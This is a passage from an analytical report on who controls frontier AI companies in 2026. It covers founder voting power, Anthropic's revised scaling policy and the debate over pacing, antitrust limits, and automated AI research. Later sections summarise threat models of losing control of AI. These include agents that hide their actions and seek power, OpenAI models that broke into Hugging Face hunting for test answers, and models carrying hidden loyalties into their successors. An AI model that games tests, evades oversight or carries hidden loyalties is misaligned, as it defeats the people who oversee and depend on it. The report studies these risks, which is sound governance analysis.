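The risk and strategy committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk and met twice in 2025. Its members are the technology investor Charles Songhurst, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the energy investor John Arnold, and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. They know a great deal about building businesses but would need outside help to judge the quality of a safety test. Kimmitt writes that the board as a whole oversaw Meta's development of frontier models in 2025, but his letter describes this as part of AI strategy and investment.

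### xAI's route into SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it reportedly gave up that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose. The status would have constrained him only weakly, because an owner with enough votes can usually remove it.

xAI bought Musk's social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both as deals between companies under common control. Musk therefore changed the laboratory's shareholders and the business it belonged to twice in less than a year.

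SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B in the filing of 20 May 2026, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). The sale of new shares was expected to lower this figure slightly, and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that an amended prospectus of 3 June put it at more than 82% after the offering. SpaceX planned to start trading on 12 June.

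Musk would remain in charge even if that percentage fell sharply. Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the directors, so he can choose that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* that SpaceX was to have nine directors, with Musk as chairman. If the company issued enough Class A stock to reduce his total to 40%, he would still elect at least five of them. In 2017, by contrast, Musk offered OpenAI's other founders a board on which his control was supposed to shrink.

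Musk's mission is to settle Mars, not to make AI safe. He could receive up to 1 billion more shares if he meets goals that include a settlement of at least a million people there, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026). A pause in AI development that reduced SpaceX's income could make that goal harder to reach.

Anthropic pays SpaceX, a competitor in AI, $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Because Musk controls the shareholder vote at SpaceX, he also has a say in how much computing a rival can get. Personal control and market concentration therefore reinforce each other.

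### What outside shareholders voted for

Shareholders put several proposals on AI to a vote at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Both boards opposed all of them, and all of them failed. The table also includes proposals to end the founders' extra votes:

| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Support among all votes | Estimated support among outside holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
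| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| End the dual-class structure | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |

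The last column is an estimate because neither company publishes results by share class. For Alphabet, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* removes all Class B votes, assuming they were cast with the board. For Meta, corpgov removes only Zuckerberg's votes. Both methods could be slightly wrong, but not by enough to change which proposals had majority support.

Results in 2025 were similar at Alphabet, where the proposal on AI data won 12.3% of the vote. Meta's 2025 ballot also had proposals on AI data oversight and deepfakes, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*, and its board opposed those too. SpaceX had not yet listed its shares when Alphabet and Meta held their 2026 meetings.

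Zuckerberg's votes made the defeats at Meta look much heavier. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records about 504 million votes for the AI data report and 4.4 billion against. Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes would account for roughly three-quarters of the opposition. But even without the founders' votes, outside shareholders would have rejected every AI proposal in the table. At Alphabet, the proposal on the board's oversight of AI, the one closest to this report's subject, won only about one in nine of their votes.

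This weakens the hope that ordinary investors would make these companies more careful. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the proposals concerned privacy, misinformation or water, and none asked the company to hold back a dangerous model. Some investors may also have wanted better oversight but thought a charter amendment was the wrong way to get it.

The pension plan of the United Church of Canada submitted the proposal on Alphabet's audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote, because Alphabet cited its new risk committee when opposing it. The proposal may have had that effect, but the timing alone does not prove it. Hennessy, who chairs the board, instead attributes the new committee to changing regulatory and operational risks.

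### The case for a founder who can say no

A founder with most of the votes can give up profit without losing his job. Suppose a delay to a new model costs Meta's shareholders $1 billion. With a 14% stake, Zuckerberg loses $140 million, which he can easily afford, and the investors who lose the other $860 million cannot vote him out. Where shares are dispersed and no founder controls the vote, shareholders can remove directors who make the same choice.

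In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model, one of its advanced AI models, over safety and security concerns. If his account is right, Meta held back a product it had spent heavily to develop, and no charity or trust had to order it to. But the account is his own, and the delay may also have been good business. A company that releases an insecure model risks lawsuits and lost customers, so a board elected by ordinary shareholders might have made the same choice.

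Founder control may make restraint easier, but other developers have given up revenue without it. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic chose not to build image and video generators, which it calls "commercially attractive", so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity. Anthropic made these decisions before its founders received their 50.1% of the votes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while preparing to sell shares.

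Alphabet's directors say founder control gives the company the flexibility "necessary to lead in a highly-competitive technology landscape", and Meta's say it lets them focus on the long term. Neither board bases its defence of founder control on restraint. A founder who can ignore investors is as free to spend more on AI as to slow down. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its losses in 2025 came largely from heavy spending on AI and its Starship rocket, according to the Miami Herald. Dispersed shareholders might have cut that spending, which would have slowed AI development at SpaceX.

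### The case against depending on one

If Zuckerberg agreed to delay a release and then changed his mind, nobody could hold him to the delay. A trust could replace directors who released a model too soon, and OpenAI's safety committee could refuse to approve the release. Meta's independent directors could vote against a release, but Zuckerberg decides whether they keep their seats. He is 41, so this arrangement could last for decades. xAI lost its public benefit status without any outside body having to agree, which suggests that similar commitments may not last.

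Meta's record on child safety shows what a founder's mistakes can cost. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings, The Straits Times reports. Equal voting rights would have let investors correct Zuckerberg, but they might not have used that power. When shareholders asked Meta in May 2026 to report on linking executives' pay to child safety, only about 11% of the votes outside his holding supported the proposal.

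Shareholders can still sue. Some Meta shareholders accused the company's directors of failing to oversee Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, over the alleged illegal harvesting of users' data. The case settled for $190 million. Such suits give directors a reason to be vigilant, but they come after the harm and do not reduce the founder's voting power.

Alphabet's structure is somewhat safer than Meta's or SpaceX's because Page and Brin have to agree. If one of them thought the other was taking a reckless risk with AI, he could side with outside shareholders and outvote him. However, the two have shared control since 1998, and outsiders cannot cause such a split.

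The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has limited Zuckerberg's control over one subject, privacy. Under its order, members of Meta's audit and privacy committee must meet special standards of independence and expertise. Only a separate committee of independent directors can recommend appointing or removing them, and an outside assessor examines Meta's privacy programme every two years. The order did not reduce Zuckerberg's voting power. A similar order on frontier AI could also leave his voting power intact while having someone he does not choose inspect the models.

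## Slowing down when rivals do not: the pacing debate of 2026

Until February 2026 Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it adopted in September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training once a model's abilities passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise.

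Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk of misuse is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but the US government had not. Some of the protections Anthropic had imagined for later models were more than any single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had judged it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

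The uncertainty is a weak reason for giving up a pledge to pause. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to wait, and Anthropic says that it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The stronger reason concerns other developers, and the new commitments depend on what those developers do. They appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

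| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
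| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one cannot show that its model is safe | No commitment to delay |

The last row, the most dangerous of the four situations, does not appear in the appendix but follows from the other three. "Highly capable" is also a high threshold, which for now means a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

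In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the new policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The research group GovAI called its first reaction "rather negative", but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also points out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

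Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve it. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so whether the trustees keep this vote depends on their influence over the directors they elect.

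### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the change has four premises:

1. The danger to the world depends on all developers' models, not just one company's.
2. If one company pauses, the others carry on.
3. The others protect their models less well.
4. A company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry.

If all four are true, a developer that pauses alone can leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

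It is hard to dispute that the danger depends on what everyone does, but the claim that rivals would carry on regardless is less certain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader that slows down may therefore slow its followers a little, since they have less to copy and less to catch up with. The claim that rivals have weaker protections may be true of Anthropic's rivals, but any company can believe it of its own rivals.

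Whether the last premise holds depends on how long the pause lasts. Safety researchers would have enough work for a few months without a new model, because they can study the models they already have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A two-year pause might leave researchers short of useful work because they would be studying outdated systems, and the company would struggle to pay for the computing it has ordered.

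Amodei also believes that a successful company can pull others towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He adds in a footnote that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. In response to the footnote, thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can improve the industry from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

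As an invented example, suppose a careful company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company trains it now, and a 1% chance if it first spends three months on safety. A less careful rival's model has a 5% chance. Adding the risks gives 7% if neither company pauses and 6% if only the careful one does. The pause reduces the total risk only slightly because most of it comes from the rival.

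Slowing down does harm only if it raises the rival's risk by more than one percentage point. That could happen if the rival won the careful company's customers and, with no competitor to be compared with, cut its safety testing. If the rival's risk rose from 5% to 7%, the total would be 8%, and the careful company should have carried on. So to justify carrying on, Anthropic would have to show that stopping would raise its rivals' risk by more than it would lower its own, not just that its rivals would keep going.

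### Why companies race anyway, and when a lone pause helps

Companies may keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower race. The numbers in the table below are again invented. Higher numbers are better for a company, and they include both its profits and its interest in avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | Company 8, rival 8 | Company 2, rival 10 |
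| **Company continues** | Company 10, rival 2 | Company 4, rival 4 |

Whatever its rival does, the company gains two points by continuing. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival pauses, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival continues. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 4, although each would get 8 if both paused. Promises to pause don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. A three-point penalty for continuing makes pausing the better choice in both cases, because continuing then earns only 7 if the rival pauses and 1 if the rival continues.

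Now suppose both companies take the danger more seriously, so continuing while the other pauses is worth only 7. Each would now rather pause if the other does, but would still rather continue if the other continues. With these numbers, a company should pause if it thinks its rival has more than a two in three chance of pausing. Outside evaluators who could confirm that a rival had stopped might be enough to stop the race here, but not in the original case.

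A costly signal could also raise that confidence. A company that gives up revenue to delay a model gives its rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that publishes an essay, because a bluffing company would be less willing to lose the money.

A company that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be first. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have the kind of lead that most clearly commits it to wait under its policy.

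If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted Anthropic's policy while their models were a few months apart, none would have a significant lead, and none could be sure that the other two were safe. None would have to delay, and each could excuse itself by truthfully saying that it was following its policy. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both already suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, an argument that a reckless company could also make.

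Anthropic's policy makes it more awkward to use rivals as an excuse for not slowing down. When the company does so, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. Outsiders can then at least check whether a company that says it needs everyone to slow down has tried to make that happen.

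### Calls to slow down together

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. The essay links to a July letter on pacing by AI company employees. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also thought the industry had been lucky with the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

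He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
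- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under that approach, companies could still use their most powerful models internally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the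 whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing Meta's own delay of a Muse model.

Altman went further at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down" before and would do so again, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that a competitive race is no reason for rash decisions. OpenAI's pauses that summer partly support him, though they followed an attack by its own models. They show that a company can pause briefly after an accident without losing its competitive position, but they don't show that it would pause for long before one has happened.

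Neither the American nor the Chinese government was enthusiastic. Alberto reports in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance.

Other critics objected to the proposal coming from Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares. A leader gains more than its rivals from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how fast others may go, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

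In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic committed on its own only to the embedded evaluators, on thezvi's reading.

### What antitrust law allows

Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a simple agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal regardless of any benefits. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can claim three times their losses.

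Under US antitrust law, competitors cannot defend an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, and held that an industry that wants an exemption on such grounds should ask Congress. AI developers that agreed to delay models because racing is dangerous would be relying on much the same argument.

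| Conduct | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because it is an independent decision |
| Companies share safety tests or write common standards | Usually lawful if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Protected, because they are petitioning the government |
| Companies agree to delay their next models by three months | Probably illegal, and possibly a crime |
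| Companies obey a delay that Congress imposes | Lawful, because they are not agreeing with each other |

Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is fairly safe under antitrust law because it doesn't limit what either company sells. If he had publicly offered to delay a model provided Anthropic did the same, regulators might have treated the offer as an invitation to collude. Companies can legally pause on their own but say that would be too damaging. They say they want a joint pause, which could violate antitrust law.

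Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is a narrow existing model: it protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has sponsored and supervised. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the act is mainly meant to increase production of what the country needs, so it would be an awkward basis for an agreement to slow AI development.

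There are good reasons for the law's suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newer competitors, which could not afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi gives for Anthropic's latest twelve months. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could not pay that much, though it would presumably need a much smaller contract.

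The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but according to the article, some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The connection is indirect, but the objection would be weaker if a regulator, rather than the company, chose the evaluator.

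Whether pacing entrenches the leading companies depends on which companies it binds. If only the three largest agreed to slow down, others could use the time to catch up, and market concentration might fall. If a law applied the same limit to every company that reached the frontier, followers could catch up with the leaders but would find it hard to overtake them. The leaders would also spend less competing with each other, while their customers waited longer for better products.

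### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that others at the meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, did not sign. Zuckerberg, who signed, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

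The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
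4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The board committee could keep directors better informed. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to rely on executives' accounts of one another. Under the accord, evaluators would report to directors as well as management. Alphabet and Meta, which have no committee devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, would have to create one or give the task to an existing committee.

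The accord does much less about who holds power. It does not change how directors are appointed, so the independent directors on the committees at Meta and SpaceX would still owe their seats to Zuckerberg and Musk. The committee's listed tasks do not include stopping a model's training or release, and the four layers do not limit how fast a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

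The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and leaves open what auditors must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, however, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, could punish a signatory for breaking its public promise. This might work against a company that never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

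### Anthropic delays a model after all

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it too had delayed the main training of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

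Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* says that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety work, with plans to add more than 100 others, and to find and fix over 18,000 internal security problems. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

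In February, Anthropic had declined to promise this kind of unilateral delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it would use up half of a three-month lead. The company's rivals did not visibly follow. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before, according to a Reuters report relayed in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). One morning's trading cannot show what a year's delay would cost, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay at all.

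Anthropic has not promised to do this again. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic may use a new frontier model in research on later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer he thinks Anthropic could wait if its rivals had to wait too.

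The waiting period is one of five elements in the law he proposes. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Regulators could also stop companies from going past certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly addresses the complaint about start-ups, and states could still pass stricter rules. It would add the penalty that, in the invented payoffs, makes pausing the better choice whatever a rival does, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

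Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not addressed how to control the officials who could switch it off. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker. A regulator with such powers would be a new concentration of power, though courts and elections can check an agency more easily than they can check a company's founders.

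Others thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In Punto Informatico's view, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, is more likely to pass a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it.

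States can act on their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their rules for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require an outside audit or set a waiting period. A developer may weaken its rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A safety promise is therefore enforceable only while the company keeps it in its rules, so Anthropic was free, seven weeks after the law took effect, to drop its pledge to pause.

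## Automated AI research: what a board hands over, and who commands it

The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November 2026 applies to using a new model to build later ones, work that the public never sees. A board can lose control of this work without voting to give it up, because researchers hand it to AI systems one task at a time.

### How much of the research AI already does

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says this system would also work under human supervision, but Fortune (2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions,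 which would be a much bigger change.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

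OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said in an amended prospectus of 2 November that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter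 as in 2024.

Despite these figures, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its amended prospectus, the company said it could imminently reach the threshold in its scaling policy, which is two years of progress in one year, but it based this on its expectations for future models rather than on current ones.

AI can write a lot of code without speeding up a project much, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. This is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes up half of a 100-day project and AI makes it 45 times faster. The coding now takes about one day, but the other 50 days of work remain, so the project takes 51 days and the pace has not quite doubled. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The easiest way to go faster is therefore to let AI systems review the code as well. Directors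 who want to know how much control people still have should ask what share of the code a person has reviewed, which the 90% figure does not measure.

All these measures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to lean either way. High figures impress investors, but they also alarm regulators.

### Why the companies want to automate more

Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, because new models bring in customers and revenue, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Human researchers are scarce and expensive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million. A company whose AI systems could do their research would save money and could release models more often. Its rivals know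 this too, so each company has a reason to automate first.

OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. The benefit depends on how much of the work companies give to safety. During a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing for AI research and development to safety. The share was 12% for the part of that research driven by AI, so automation favoured safety somewhat, but the other 88% still went to other work.

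Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Models that help build their successors could also pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The data on the pace of research also arrive late, so the company may notice a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

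Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. Infobae reports that the company is considering a change to its scaling policy to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and build their own successors.

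### How people could lose control of the systems

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he explained why he thought the danger was now acute. Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research. He takes OpenAI to be predicting that this could happen within 18 months. His own estimate ranges from several months to several years.
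2. Once they can, every improvement in training or algorithms also improves the researchers or increases their number, and they then find further improvements. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligent AI.
3. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done.
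4. Rapid progress would make it harder to align the systems with what people want, and would quickly raise the cost of failing.
5. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.

He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These are his own estimates and do not come from a model.

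The second step is the most uncertain. Research normally gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of that workforce takes six months. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4, because each starts with twice as many researchers. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5. In this example, progress speeds up if the factor is below two and slows down if it is above two. Christiano says the existing evidence is very uncertain but suggests the loop might be strong enough to keep speeding up.

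Other estimates vary widely. Transformer cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to 20 times faster. Tom Davidson, who studies the question at the nonprofit Forethought, has suggested that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a year. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* predicts that speed will be limited, at least at first, because some parts of the work are hard to automate. For example, writing code may be much easier for an AI system than negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help.

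The evidence for the third step is better than it used to be. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the solutions to a test, as one would expect of agents trained to score well by any means. This doesn't show that they were seeking lasting power. Christiano's argument requires the same tendency to become far more dangerous in more capable systems, and nobody can yet test that directly.

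A director can act on the argument without accepting his percentages. The argument implies that the most dangerous period could begin inside a company, before it releases anything, and could end within months.

### How a few people could gain control through them

Promises to keep humans in charge do not specify which humans. A company could honour such a promise by giving one executive command of all its AI systems.

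Davidson and his Forethought colleagues Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, such as a government's leaders or an AI company's executives, could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that obstacle. The report describes three ways such a seizure of power could happen.

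The most overt is **loyalty to one person**, where the head of an organisation replaces its staff with AI systems that follow the head's orders even when those orders break the organisation's rules. According to the report, this is particularly worrying in armies and governments. In a company, the equivalent would be systems that obey the chief executive over the board.

**Hidden loyalties** are harder to discover. Someone with control over a model's training could make it appear to serve all its users while it secretly advanced one person's interests. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Anthropic's warning about inherited flaws would then apply to sabotage as well as accidents. A government that bought the model for its own offices might be installing a system that secretly worked for someone else.

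The third route is **exclusive access**. A developer's leaders can use a new model before the public, the government or rival companies have anything like it. They could direct thousands of copies to plan strategy, influence people or find weaknesses in computer systems. This advantage would be much larger if automated research put the company's internal models far ahead of everyone else's.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people who misuse AI, systems with the wrong goals, or society-wide effects that nobody intended. It places the concentration of power in the last group. But the people in Forethought's scenarios concentrate power deliberately, so these scenarios fit better under misuse. Unusually, the culprits run the company whose safeguards are supposed to prevent that misuse.

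Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A method that made models follow instructions perfectly would greatly reduce the risk that Christiano describes, but it would also give a dishonest executive a more dependable workforce.

### What happens when the workers cannot resign

Executives cannot run an AI developer alone. If a chief executive ordered something illegal or reckless, researchers could refuse, warn a director or leave. The threat of mass resignation helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

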